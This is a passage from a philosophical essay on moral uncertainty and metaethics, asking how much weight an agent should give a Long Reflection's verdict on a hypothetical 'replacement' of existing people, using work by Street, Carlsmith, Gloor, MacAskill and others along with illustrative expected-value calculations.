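She would also be wrong to assume that everyone alive shares the values she wants to protect. The economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a future society of emulations, which are computer copies of human brains. In an online discussion of his objections to the Long Reflection, one reader said that Hanson had no strong interest in making the future good by present values. The reader quoted the blogger Scott Alexander, who conceded that our ancestors would have been as horrified by our world as some of us would be by the one Hanson describes. Alexander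 admitted that people's values were provincial and arbitrary, but wondered whether they could at some point defend them anyway.

Hanson replied that he does have values, and that the world in his book probably contains more of what he values than today's world does. If so, the charge of indifference is mistaken. His values are present values too, and they favour the change. An appeal to "our" values therefore can't settle the disagreement, so the critics have to argue for the particular things they want to keep.

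Hanson also argues that a Long Reflection, though meant to keep humanity's options open, would change present values by making people more conservative. After centuries of preventing almost all irreversible change, many people would come to see a static world as proper and even ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today would reject the idea of reflecting on what is good as confusing or senseless, expect their present views to survive it, or see the self that emerged as an undesirable alien. They give the example of someone buying a birthday present for his partner who suspects that, after countless years of ethical reflection, he would want to spend the money differently, perhaps because he could no longer justify putting his partner's interests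 above a stranger's. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that he would do as his reflective self recommends. Other people might accept reflection only within limits, much as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice.

Hearing a short explanation of the arguments might not change people's minds either, because appreciating them might take millions of years and a far better intellect. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

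They offer no survey to support their conjecture, and it concerns what people would do, which may not be what they should do. It gives the agent little support, since most slaveholders would presumably have rejected their reflective selves too. The birthday present example helps her more, because many people would think the buyer right to ignore his reflective self. He owes his partner something that he doesn't owe a stranger, and a self that had lost all sense of this might seem to have forgotten something important. But buying a birthday present takes little away from anyone else, and the same loyalty would be harder to defend if other people lost a great deal because of it.

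## Must metaethics be settled first?

Whether the consistent slaveholder is making a mistake depends on whether there are moral facts, and the same may be true of the agent's refusal of replacement. So it seems that she can't decide how much weight to give the participants' verdict until she knows whether moral facts exist. If so, she may have to wait for the Long Reflection itself, because philosophers have disagreed about this since Plato.

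### Six readings of one conflict

Realists disagree about what kind of fact a moral fact is. Non-naturalists think that moral facts exist in addition to everything science could describe. Carlsmith's *The despair of normative realism bot* describes the version held by David Enoch, the critic of idealisation. On Enoch's view, alien scientists whose theories left out our reasons to prevent pain would be missing something as real as the speed of light. Naturalists think that moral facts are facts about the natural world, for instance about what makes people's lives go well.

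With the anti-realist views, that gives the agent six ways to understand her conflict with the reflection:

| View | What it means if the verdict contradicts her | How much weight the verdict gets |
|---|---|---|
| Non-naturalist realism | She or the participants are wrong about a fact outside the natural world | As much as the reflection's reliability justifies, which is very little if nothing connects human judgement to such facts |
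| Naturalist realism | She or the participants are wrong about a natural fact | As much as its reliability justifies, and people have a better chance of checking it |
| Idealising subjectivism | She is wrong if her own idealised self would agree with the verdict; otherwise both sides may be right | Decisive if it is her idealised self's verdict and the idealisation was a good one; if other people reached it, only a clue to what that self would think |
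| Simple subjectivism | She and the participants want different things | None in itself, unless she now wants to defer |
| Expressivism | She and the participants have opposed attitudes, and she may come to see theirs as an improvement on hers | As much as she trusts whatever changed their attitudes |
| Error theory | Both sides are wrong, because nothing is right or wrong | No moral weight, though she may still care what thoughtful people came to want |

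The realist rows also depend on the claim that people can know some moral truths. Most realists accept this claim, but according to *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, it isn't essential to realism. A realist who rejected it could ignore the verdict as completely as any error theorist.

*Science-informed normativity* (2022) attributes most moral progress to science rather than to moral debate. When a scientific discovery causes the conflict, on nearly every view in the table the agent has reason to listen to the Reflection. Metaethics matters more in the hard version of the replacement case, where she already knows the facts.

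### Does reflection track moral facts?

Sharon Street's 2006 paper "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" gives a reason to doubt that reflection could detect independent moral truths even if they existed. Natural selection has strongly influenced what humans value. People who avoided death, looked after their children and returned favours left more descendants than people who didn't. Street asks realists how this influence relates to moral truth.

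If selection shaped people's values without any relation to moral truth, it would be a remarkable coincidence for those values to be anywhere near the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. Alternatively, perhaps grasping moral truths helped our ancestors survive. That is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks a better one is that caring for children helped people leave descendants whether or not it was right.

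Realists who hope that reflection could correct for selection's influence on moral beliefs face a difficulty, because people judge some of those beliefs by relying on others that selection also influenced. Carlsmith makes a similar point with a robot that aims to follow a ranking of possible worlds, kept in an envelope inside Mount Everest. The robot can't reach the envelope, so it treats its own intuitions as evidence of the ranking. It then learns that the process that produced those intuitions had no connection with the envelope. Studying its intuitions for another ten thousand years would not help, since the ranking could be anything. Carlsmith regards this as a very serious problem for non-naturalism.

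Street's challenge undermines the agent's own view as much as it undermines the reflection's verdict. Suppose she begins undecided about whether replacement is wrong and treats her own careful judgement and the verdict as evidence, using the earlier error rates and ignoring distortion. Her credence that replacement is wrong is then 0.53. Now suppose she gives a 30% chance that human moral judgements are unrelated to the truth, in which case she and the participants would each condemn replacement half the time whatever the truth was. Her credence that replacement is wrong becomes 0.51. Her credence that human moral judgements are unrelated to the truth rises from 0.30 to 0.56, because she and the participants disagree, which two fairly reliable judges would seldom do.

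Enoch has a well-known reply. If survival is good, then selection, which favoured whatever helped people survive, also pushed them towards some true beliefs about value. This assumes a moral truth in order to explain how anyone could know one, though realists answer that every explanation of knowledge has to assume something. It gives the agent little help in any case, because both sides think survival is good. They disagree about whether the survival of people who already exist should take priority, and selection would have given her that preference whether or not it is justified. (The participants can't take much comfort in this either. Their belief that happiness is good has an equally obvious evolutionary explanation.)

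Naturalists can point to observable facts about health, pleasure and the satisfaction of desires, but Street argues that they would have to rely on the same evolved judgements to decide which natural facts are the moral ones. She concludes that value depends on people's attitudes, so there is no independent standard that evolved values could fail to meet. An agent who accepts this conclusion should give the verdict less weight as evidence of an independent truth, but may also become more confident of views like idealising subjectivism, on which reflection has authority for a different reason.

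### Can an expressivist be unsure?

The calculations so far assign the agent moral credences, which she might not be able to have if expressivism were true. Michael Smith explained the difficulty in his 2002 paper "Evaluation, Uncertainty and Motivation". Moral judgements vary in certitude (how sure someone is of them) and in importance (how much she thinks is at stake). The agent may be almost certain that breaking a lunch date is a minor wrong, and much less certain that replacement would be an enormous good. If a moral judgement is a desire or something like one, its strength can represent its certitude or its importance, but not both.

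Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson examined several ways around this problem in "Expressivism and Moral Certitude" (2009), and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord develop their arguments in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). One is to treat certitude as resistance to new information, so that being sure that replacement is wrong means being unlikely to give up one's opposition to it. But someone can be certain of her opinions at each moment even if they change with every newspaper she reads. If the agent predicts that reflection would change her mind, this shows that her view isn't robust, but she still has to ask whether it should also make her less certain.

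Another idea is that the strength of the agent's desire to prevent replacement represents how important she thinks preventing it is, and the strength of her desire to have that desire represents her certitude. Bykvist and Olson imagine a demon who will harm your family unless you desire to keep your promises. You would then strongly want to have that desire, but the threat wouldn't make you any surer that promises matter.

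On James Lenman's account, which is especially relevant to the Long Reflection, how sure a person is that an act is wrong depends on how strongly she believes that an improved version of herself would disapprove of it. If she were 70% confident that her improved self would endorse replacement, she would thereby be 70% certain that replacement is right. She would not have to decide separately how much weight to give the forecast. Bykvist and Olson object that for any factual description of the improved self, a person can still wonder whether what it approves of is right. Carlsmith had this doubt about the alien version of himself that he called galaxy Joe, and Lenman's account can't represent it.

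Michael Ridge tried to make room for that doubt by making moral certainty depend partly on how strongly the person desires to do what her ideal adviser would approve of, relative to her other desires. But then falling in love would make her less certain of all her moral views, because her new desires would make this desire relatively weaker. If Ridge used absolute strength instead, a bout of depression could eliminate her moral certainty.

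Andrew Sepielli has a more elaborate suggestion, that to think an act is wrong is to favour blaming people for it. How strongly one favours blame represents certitude, and how much blame one favours represents importance. These can vary separately, but depression or a demon could still reduce how strongly one favours blame. It is also hard to compare the strength of such an attitude with that of an ordinary belief, yet anyone can be surer that 2 + 2 = 4 than that replacement is wrong.

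MacAskill and colleagues treat moral uncertainty as a problem for expressivism, because people obviously are uncertain about morality, and leading expressivists agree that their theory has to allow for this. So the agent doesn't have to give up her moral credences just because expressivism might be true. MacAskill and colleagues don't claim that expressivists can never solve the problem, but nobody has yet given a satisfactory account of how much a verdict should change those credences if expressivism is true.

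Expressivists also need to explain what it is to be wrong. On Simon Blackburn's account, a person who thinks she might be wrong about something is thinking that some improvement in her outlook might lead her to change her mind. Suppose a moral view is so stable that its holder would keep it through every change she would count as an improvement. Andy Egan's 2007 paper "Quasi-Realism and Fundamental Moral Error" points out that, on Blackburn's account, she can't think this view might be wrong, but she can think that someone else's equally stable view is wrong if it conflicts with hers. Oddly, each person therefore seems to have a guarantee against this kind of error that nobody else has.

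If the agent's objection to replacement were stable in this way, she could dismiss the verdict, and the participants could likewise dismiss her. A defender of Blackburn might say that she can also doubt her standards of improvement. But she would then need another standard to judge them by, which is the same circularity that was a problem for attempts to define an idealised self. On this view, the verdict's weight depends on whether she regards the Long Reflection as an improvement. If she does, the prediction that it would change her mind is a reason to think she may be wrong now.

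### Reasons not to wait

In *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor argues that deferring to moral reflection makes sense on several metaethical views. If there is an independent moral truth, a person's idealised values can hopefully track it, and if they can't, she never had a chance of finding it. If there is no such truth, she can still learn something that matters to her from her idealised values. She can therefore start reflecting without first deciding whether such a truth exists. Gloor makes an exception for people who care only about following non-natural moral truths. They might have no interest in what their idealised selves want if those selves had failed to find such truths.

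The claim that she otherwise never had a chance is too hasty, because her present judgement might be right and a flawed reflection might lead her away from it. Gloor's argument is a better reason to reflect than to accept whatever reflection concludes. The same is true of Carlsmith's similar claim that reaching a wise future, in which people understand these questions better, is a sensible aim on many metaethical views. Someone could agree with Carlsmith, help to bring about a Long Reflection, and still refuse to be replaced when it was over.

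Gloor pictures the possible moral views as a landscape partly hidden by fog. Someone who can see the whole landscape and finds one unmistakable mountain is justified in being a realist. If she finds several mountains, each a complete and defensible morality, she is justified in being an anti-realist. Most people see a lot of fog, and the more there is, the more reason they have to keep looking, whichever landscape it hides. Even someone who thinks she can see separate hills may be looking at the lower slopes of one huge mountain. A person who has formed no moral convictions should therefore do much the same thing whether realism or anti-realism is true.

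Requiring the agent to settle metaethics first would also lead to a regress. Whether there are moral facts is a difficult philosophical question, and the obvious way to make progress on it is a long period of careful inquiry. But if she can't give weight to the conclusions of such an inquiry until she has settled metaethics, she can't use it to settle metaethics.

This regress is less serious than it looks if metaethics has true answers even when ethics doesn't. An error theorist thinks it is true that there are no moral facts, just as it is true that there is no phlogiston. The agent could treat a conclusion about whether moral facts exist as ordinary evidence without first deciding what moral claims mean. Gloor grants that it is debatable whether metaethical beliefs can be right or wrong in this way, but he thinks at least some of them imply predictions, such as that careful people would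 eventually agree.

She should still ask how reliable the participants would be about metaethics. Carlsmith wonders whether moral philosophers believe in moral facts partly because people devote their careers to subjects they think are real. He has heard the same explanation for why so many philosophers of religion believe in God. The people most willing to spend their lives on a Long Reflection might also be unusually inclined to believe in moral facts, and if it lasted ten thousand years, they would have a large stake in those facts existing.

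The participants' metaethical conclusions could also change what their moral verdict means. If they became simple subjectivists and then endorsed replacement, they would be telling the agent what they wanted. If they became error theorists, they could not consistently conclude that replacement was right.

### When the answer makes a difference

The agent, however, has a strong conviction, and the metaethical views differ on how she should treat it. A realist has to treat her confidence as evidence and ask how often such confidence is justified, and her attachment to the view adds no weight. An anti-realist may think the attachment matters for its own sake. So two people with the same evidence and the same view of replacement could reasonably respond differently to the same verdict because one is a realist and the other is not.

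Gloor thinks some people defer too much to a Long Reflection because they assume that nothing matters unless realism is true, so they stake everything on finding the one true morality. Others defer too little because they assume that an anti-realist can't be wrong about her own values. Someone who hasn't thought about metaethics at all may well be making one of these mistakes.

One reader objected that he was too confused about consciousness and other questions to form moral convictions safely, since he might hear a persuasive argument tomorrow against whatever he decided today. Gloor replied that having a conviction is little more than being very confident that one won't change one's mind, and doesn't require making oneself unable to. That seems right, but it means a conviction gives the agent less protection than she might want, because she loses it if the participants' arguments persuade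 her.

### Combining the views

She could also give each metaethical view a credence and combine their advice. Let the weight of the verdict run from 0, if she should ignore it, to 1, if it should completely replace her present view. Suppose that this weight is 0.8 if realism is true, 0.9 if idealising subjectivism is true, and 0.1 if neither is. If she multiplies each weight by her credence in the view and adds the results, credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give

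0.4 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.62.

The outcome for some other credences is as follows. All these figures are illustrative.

| Credence in realism | Credence in idealising subjectivism | Credence in neither | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 |

The result hardly changes between the first row and the second, even though most of her credence in realism moves to idealising subjectivism. It changes a lot in the last row, where she doubles her credence that neither view is true. With these weights, she has to decide whether reflection has authority on any account of what morality is, but she can leave open whether there are independent moral facts.

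But that conclusion depends on the weights, which may be too high for the hard version of the replacement case. After allowing for distortion, the agent gave only 0.31 credence to the claim that replacement is right. If she uses 0.31 instead of 0.8 as the weight under realism, the three rows give about 0.42, 0.60 and 0.30, so it matters whether she believes in realism or idealising subjectivism. But if her idealised self has also become so strange to her that she gives its opinion a weight of only 0.3, the results are 0.24, 0.24 and 0.18, and the choice between the two views again makes almost no difference. So she has to settle metaethics only to the extent that the views she takes seriously would give the verdict different weights. She can often find out whether they do by examining the reflection itself.

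A serious weakness of the method is that the weights may not measure the same thing. Under realism, the weight reflects how good the verdict is as evidence. Under idealising subjectivism, it reflects how likely it is that her own idealised self would reach the same verdict, and how far she trusts the idealisation. The 0.1 under "neither" might reflect only respect for people who have thought hard. The average of three such numbers is not a credence that replacement is right, so she can't simply put 0.62 into the expected value rule.

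The method also assumes that the stakes are equal on every view. Suppose instead that everything matters ten times as much if realism is true. If she therefore counts realism ten times as heavily, the weight in the first row rises from 0.62 to 0.76, and the weight in the last row from 0.40 to 0.66. She would then give the verdict considerable weight even if she thought realism only 20% likely.

MacAskill and colleagues compare moral theories that share no common scale by adjusting each theory's values so that their variance across the available options is the same. If the only options are to replace people or to refuse, the two then differ by the same amount under every theory, and the decision becomes a vote weighted by credence. For theories that only rank options, they use a voting rule that gives an option points for each option it beats.

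Neither method works for error theory, which doesn't rank the options at all. MacAskill's "The Infectiousness of Nihilism" (2013) points out that error theory makes the value of an act undefined rather than zero. If one term in a sum is undefined, so is the sum, so even a tiny credence in error theory could stop an agent from comparing any two acts. The book discusses a related problem in which someone is 99.99% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.01% to a view on which nobody's well-being can be compared with anyone else's. A natural way of combining the two views implies that she can't say whether saving a hundred lives is better than curing one headache. The book avoids this by equalising the variances, but that requires some way of filling in the missing comparisons, and error theory has no comparisons to fill in.

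### Betting on realism

Some philosophers would solve that problem by leaving error theory out. In "Rejecting Ethical Deflationism" (2006), Jacob Ross argued that people deciding what to do should set aside theories on which no option is better than any other, even if those theories are probably true. A person loses nothing by ignoring such a theory if it is true, and if it is false she has done better by acting on a theory that does distinguish between her options.

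The realist's wager extends this argument to every metaethical view except non-naturalist realism. The wagerer thinks that nothing, or almost nothing, matters unless there are non-natural moral facts, so she acts as though there are, however unlikely she thinks it. Carlsmith's robot could do the same when it started to suspect that there was no envelope in Mount Everest. No act would rank above any other if the envelope didn't exist, so the robot could ignore that possibility and spend its life looking for hidden platinum chests.

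Carlsmith tests the wager by imagining a deal offered by an angel who knows whether non-naturalist realism is true. If it is true, she will give you a hundred dollars. If it is false, she will burn you, your family and a hundred innocent children alive. If you think non-naturalist realism is 1% likely, accepting means a 99% chance of more than a hundred horrible deaths for an expected gain of one dollar. The wager implies that you should accept, because the deaths would happen only if they didn't matter. Carlsmith thinks the deal is obviously terrible.

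Replacement could have the same structure. Suppose the agent thinks non-naturalist realism is 10% likely to be true, and that replacement has a 0.7 chance of being right if it is. If realism is false, she thinks other moral standards apply, and that replacement has only a 0.1 chance of being right by those standards. Her overall credence that replacement is right is 0.16, so she should refuse unless the gain would be more than 5.25 times the loss. If she acts as though realism were certain, she will use 0.7 instead, and will help to kill everyone alive even if the gain is only half the loss and she thinks realism is 90% likely to be false.

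A wagerer can object that these cases are unfair, since hardly anyone is certain that nothing matters without non-natural facts. But giving up that certainty weakens the wager. In another of Carlsmith's cases, one button saves a single life if non-naturalist realism is true, and a second button saves some number of lives if it is false. Someone might have 10% credence in non-naturalist realism, 1% in the view that things matter in a purely natural world, and 89% in nothing mattering. On the wagerer's reasoning, she should press the first button unless the second would save more than ten lives. If the second would save nine, she would choose a 10% chance of saving one person over a 90% chance of saving nine. Carlsmith would press the second button even if it gave only a 50% chance of saving one.

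The wagerer might add that lives matter more if realism is true, because objective value is more important than value that depends on people's attitudes. If they matter ten times as much, the second button would have to save more than a hundred people. Carlsmith feels some pull towards such adjustments but sees a simple reason not to make them. Two people who hold the same moral theory and disagree only about metaethics can agree on how much a life matters. Once extra importance is allowed, divine commands might have even more of it than Parfit's non-natural truths. If the multiple claimed for those commands were large enough, they would decide every bet unless we were certain that no god exists.

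Carlsmith also disputes the claim behind Ross's argument, that a person has nothing to lose if nothing matters. If there are no moral facts, then no fact requires her to be indifferent to being burned alive. She would still want not to be burned, and so would the children. Carlsmith imagines a court in which a representative of each metaethical view says what should happen. The representative of the world without moral facts begs the judge to refuse Martha's offer. The judge throws her out because she talks only about what people want, and the court accepts only claims about what ought to happen. Carlsmith thinks it would be fairer to hear her.

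Some people who accept the wager say instead that without realism they would have no way to work out what matters, so their deliberation could succeed only if realism is true. This may be true of some people, but Carlsmith doubts it is true of most. He imagines learning for certain that only the natural world exists, and then finding a deer caught in barbed wire. He would free it, and he wouldn't feel that his reasons had disappeared.

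Another objection is that the wager may not make sense. Brian Tomasik, in *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails*, compares it to praying to an all-good square circle because of the enormous benefits it would bring if it existed. Someone who thinks non-natural moral facts are incoherent regards them as impossible, not as an unlikely possibility with high stakes. She may be wrong that they are incoherent, and many able philosophers think she is, so she still has some credence to bet on. But the objection makes it harder for her to say what she should do if such facts exist. They could favour replacement or oppose it, and if Street is right, she has no way to tell which.

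### Betting on agreement

Gloor treats the wagers on non-naturalist and naturalist realism separately. He advises against the non-naturalist wager, which he thinks begs the question, since anyone making it must already assume that their actions matter far less without non-natural facts. If naturalist realism is true, as he understands it, careful, well-informed people who want to do good impartially would end up agreeing about what that involves. The naturalist wager is a more modest bet on this convergence, made by staying as open-minded as possible so that reflection has the best chance of finding whatever everyone would agree on.

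This bet makes sense for someone who sees several defensible moralities and prefers none of them, since she loses nothing by continuing to look. Someone who already has a conviction does lose something by reopening the question. Gloor argues that this loss would be as bad as missing the one true morality, because in both cases she cares about the content of her view, such as the help it requires her to give other people. Realism is true if and only if everyone else would come to care about the same things after reflection, but he doesn't see why other people's opinions should change how much those things matter to her.

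The agent objects to replacement because it would kill people. Her objection doesn't depend on whether strangers would share it after ten thousand years of thought, and killing would not seem less serious to her if she learned that they wouldn't. But some people hold, as part of their moral convictions, that those convictions are correct for everyone. They might feel they had lost something important if reflection showed that other people would never agree. Gloor's argument is weaker for them, because they care about more than the content of their views.

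There is also a practical argument for betting on convergence. If people reach very different conclusions on reflection, a future that follows other people's conclusions may have little value by the agent's standards, so she has less to gain by protecting it. If their conclusions converge, the future may go very well by everyone's standards, including hers. On this argument, she should focus on the possibility of convergence because her efforts would achieve more if it happened. However, people who never agree might still bargain, and those with similar upbringings might end up with similar values. More importantly, the argument concerns which futures are worth working for. It gives her no reason to think replacement is right, or to treat a verdict as though everyone would agree with it when she expects they wouldn't.

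Gloor concludes that neither metaethical view can outweigh the other regardless of their probabilities, so how far a person should defer depends on how likely she thinks each view is. If she already has a conviction and a low credence in naturalist realism, her reason to reopen the question is correspondingly weak. The result is a mixture like the one above, without a multiplier in favour of realism.

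### Falling back in order

She could put the views in order instead of averaging them, and go to the next only if the one before it fails. Nick Bostrom suggested something similar for a superintelligent AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). Its designers could tell it to do what is morally right. If the AI found it sufficiently probable that there were no suitable moral truths, it would follow humanity's coherent extrapolated volition instead, or shut itself down. The designers wouldn't have to settle metaethics themselves, because the instructions would cover both possibilities.

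The agent could adopt a similar rule. If there are moral facts, she treats the verdict as evidence about them. If there are none, she asks what her idealised self would think, provided she can recognise its improvements as improvements. If that gives no clear answer, she keeps her present values. This avoids adding weights that measure different things. But she doesn't know whether there are moral facts, so she needs a threshold for moving to the next step. A small change in her credence near that threshold could reverse her decision about replacement, whereas with a mixture it would alter the verdict's weight only slightly.

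## What should an agent do before the verdict is known?

The agent may have to act before anyone settles metaethics or holds a Long Reflection. For example, other people might ask her to support replacement or a permanent ban on it. She needs a rule for turning her credences into a choice. Philosophers have proposed several, and a simple example, such as choosing dinner, can show how they differ.

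In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) imagine Kira choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to the view that only human welfare matters, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most. She gives 30% to the view that pigs matter but clams don't, 10% to the view that all animals matter, and 20% to the view that eating pork is always wrong. If she acts on the view she thinks most likely, she orders the pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. If she also considers how serious each possible wrong would be, she probably orders the curry.

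### Following the likeliest view

"My Favourite Theory" is the rule that one should act on the moral theory one has the highest credence in. Under this rule, someone who is 90% confident that replacement is wrong may still have to support it, because her confidence may be divided among many theories about why it is wrong. If ten such theories have 9% each and the total view has the other 10%, the total view is her favourite theory, so she must support replacement.

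Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman tried to prevent this by counting two theories as one if the agent is certain she will never face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues object that such certainty is rare. They imagine Tracy, who is 98% sure that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She doesn't know how much more, so she divides this credence among 98 versions of the theory, which disagree only in unusual cases. Her remaining 2% goes to utilitarianism, which becomes her favourite theory.

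Choosing the option most likely to be permissible avoids this problem, because the agent would refuse replacement however she divided up her reasons for opposing it. But this rule ignores how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues describe Susan, who must choose between three options and is evenly split on whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters. Two options are each right on one view and extremely wrong on the other. The third is slightly wrong on both. It seems the sensible choice, although she is certain that it is wrong, and neither rule would let her choose it.

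### Counting the stakes

MacAskill and colleagues prefer to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Under a given moral theory, an option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. The agent averages this across theories, weighting each theory by her credence in it, and chooses the option with the highest average. For replacement, this is the same as the earlier expected value rule.

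One argument for the rule is that people already treat factual uncertainty this way. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who is unsure whether chickens are persons. She doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about which experiences make something a person. If factual and moral doubts called for different rules, she might have to spend a lot of money finding out which kind she had before deciding what to eat, which seems absurd.

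The rule needs a common scale for the two views, and the choice of scale can decide the replacement case. Suppose on the agent's present view, killing someone is 1,000 times as bad as failing to create a happy person. On the total view, only the amount of well-being matters. She could set the scale by assuming that the two views agree on how bad killing is, or that they agree on how good it is to create someone.

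Suppose an agent could kill a person who has 50 units of well-being still to come and replace him with a newcomer who would have 80. On the agent's present view, replacement scores −1,000 for the killing and +1 for the newcomer, or −999. If she scales the two views so that the killing is equally bad on both, 50 units are worth 1,000 points, and replacement gains 600 on the total view. Its expected score is then positive once her credence in the total view passes about 62%. If she instead scales them so that creating the newcomer is equally good on both, 80 units are worth one point, replacement gains less than 0.4, and she needs a credence above 99.9%. If she gives the two scales equal credence, she needs about 77%. The scale with the higher stakes therefore has more influence on the threshold, even though she thinks it no more likely than the other.

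### When tiny credences take over

High stakes can also make a very unlikely view decisive, as in MacAskill's example of the lie that would save a hundred lives. If the agent gives a 0.1% chance to a view on which replacing everyone would gain 1,000,000, and replacement would lose 100 if that view is false, then under the rule she should replace everyone, even though she is 99.9% sure that doing so is wrong.

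Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Jacob Ross considered either accepting a fanatical theory's conclusions or denying that anyone should give such a theory more than an infinitesimal credence. MacAskill and colleagues reject both. If every thoughtful person they knew came to accept an absolute moral prohibition after long reflection, they would take that as evidence for the prohibition, so their current credence in it can't be zero.

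Accepting the conclusions doesn't help either, because there are fanatical theories on both sides. The agent should give some credence to the view that killing is infinitely wrong, and some to the view that it is infinitely wrong not to create the newcomers. The expected values of replacement and of refusing are then both undefined.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that the same difficulty arises without moral uncertainty, for instance if there is a small chance that churchgoers will enter an infinitely good heaven. They expect whatever solves the problem in such cases to solve it for moral uncertainty too, but they know of no fully satisfactory solution. One could cap the value of any outcome, but the right choice might then depend on how much value the past contained, and the rule would give bizarre results near the cap.

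Brian Weatherson is suspicious of anyone who argues, like Pascal, that we must act as if a view is right once we admit that it might be. MacAskill and colleagues share the suspicion but blame careless use of the rule, because people who argue this way usually consider one risky view and forget the risks on the other side. In the replacement case, a critic who points out how much the newcomers stand to gain should also consider views on which killing several billion people is worse than the agent thinks. Considering both sides corrects one-sided arguments, but it does not help an agent who has already done so and finds that the choice still depends on a tiny credence.

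### A moral parliament

Another approach limits the influence of unlikely views without putting every theory on one scale. Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote. He thought this metaphor was roughly right but not literally correct.

If the majority always won, 51 delegates could ignore the other 49. Newberry and Ord therefore suggest giving each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. The agent's parliament would have 90 delegates against replacement and 10 in favour. If they could not agree, she would have to hold a lottery with a 10% chance of killing everyone alive.

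The 90 delegates have a strong incentive to prevent this. They could offer the other 10 a large share of uninhabited space for creating happy people, or their votes on some other question, and all 100 might then support the compromise. Bostrom's sketch also avoids a real lottery, because the delegates negotiate as though their votes were lottery tickets but the option with the most votes wins. If the talks failed, the agent would refuse.

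A theory with one delegate in a thousand has little to bargain with, however much its supporters think is at stake. But the result depends on how the delegates bargain and whether they may make threats. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) makes the idea of bargaining between delegates more precise. Even so, if the delegates can only accept or reject replacement and have nothing to trade, their bargaining can't reflect which side has more at stake.

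She may also be unsure which of these rules is right. She could choose among them by expected value, but she is unsure about that rule too, and a further rule would raise the same question. At her starting credence of 0.9, she can avoid the problem if all the rules favour refusal. Maximising expected choiceworthiness might not favour it if the newcomers have enough to gain.

### What waiting is worth

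The agent may also be able to wait. The EA Forum's *Option value* defines option value as the value of being able to delay a decision. Environmental economists use it to measure what people gain by putting off something irreversible. She could refuse to take part in replacement now without committing herself to either view of it or making her refusal permanent.

Suppose she can support a permanent ban on replacement, support replacement itself, or wait for the verdict. Her credence that replacement is wrong is 0.7, roughly what she might settle on after considering how many confident moral judgements have been mistaken. Acting on the right view is worth 100 and acting on the wrong one is worth −50. Waiting costs 10. (All these figures, and those in the rest of the example, are illustrative.) If she acts on her present view today, the expected value is

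0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−50) = 55.

Now suppose the verdict will be right 90% of the time, whichever view is true. If she waits and follows it, the expected value is

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−50) − 10 = 75.

Waiting is therefore better by 20. With a reliability of *r*, following the verdict is worth 150*r* − 60, which exceeds 55 only if *r* is above about 77%.

If the verdict were less than 70% reliable, it could never change her choice, because even if it favoured replacement, she would still think replacement more likely wrong than right. She would lose 10 by waiting and then do what she had already planned. More generally, when the stakes are equal, as here, the verdict can change her choice only if its reliability is higher than her confidence in her present view. If she began 90% confident, waiting would be worthwhile only if the verdict were more than about 97% reliable.

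A compromise that is available only now makes waiting less attractive. Suppose she could let people create the newcomers on distant planets without killing anyone, and that this would be worth 60 on either view. Waiting must then be worth more than 60 instead of 55, so the verdict must be more than 80% reliable.

But she might still be able to compromise after hearing the verdict. She could then support the ban if the verdict confirms her view, and accept the compromise if a moderately reliable verdict contradicts it. In that case, waiting is worthwhile if the verdict's reliability is above about 70.5%.

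| Reliability of the verdict | Value of waiting if no compromise is possible afterwards | Value of waiting if the compromise stays open |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 45 | 57 |
| 75% | 52.5 | 63 |
| 80% | 60 | 66 |
| 90% | 75 | 75 |

The baseline for the first column of values is 55, or 60 if she could compromise today, and the baseline for the second is 60. The two columns are equal at 90% because she would then trust the verdict enough to follow it even if it favoured replacement. At 65%, the verdict can change her choice if the compromise stays open, but the gain is too small to justify the cost.

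The reflection described earlier, with its 20% chance of distortion, would give this agent the right answer about 80% of the time. Waiting for it would be worth about 59, slightly more than acting on her present view but slightly less than accepting a compromise available only now. The case for waiting is therefore sensitive to error rates that nobody can measure.

MacAskill and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a charitable foundation with $10 million to spend. Its leader can pay for malaria nets or for a campaign to get hens out of cages. On the view that the hens' conditions matter, the campaign would do 38 times as much good as the nets, but she gives that view only 1% credence, so the nets are her best choice at present.

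They calculate that it would be worth paying up to $3.7 million to learn for certain whether the hens' conditions matter. Philosophical research that gave the right answer 90% of the time would be worth about $2.3 million. At 75% it would be worth about $300,000, and at 70% it would be worth nothing, because she would buy the nets whatever the research concluded.

They suggest estimating the value of further study by asking how often past study changed one's mind for good reasons, and how much that affected one's choices. They acknowledge that some changes of mind may just be overreactions to new arguments. For replacement, she could study the arguments for a few years and see whether they changed her view, which is far less demanding than asking all of humanity to pause. If they hardly did, that would be some evidence about what she could learn from more study, but weak evidence about what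 ten thousand years of collective inquiry would find.

### Obey, veto or divide

An agent who waits also has to decide how much control over her choice to give up. She could promise in advance to obey the verdict or keep a veto. Suppose the reflection has a 20% chance of being distorted, and its verdict is right 50% of the time if it is distorted and 95% of the time if it is not. The verdict is then right 86% of the time overall, and a promise to obey is worth 69 after subtracting the loss from waiting.

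A veto could be worth more. Suppose an inquiry can establish whether the reflection was distorted. The agent follows the verdict unless it was, in which case she acts on her present view. She will be right 90% of the time, and waiting is worth 75.

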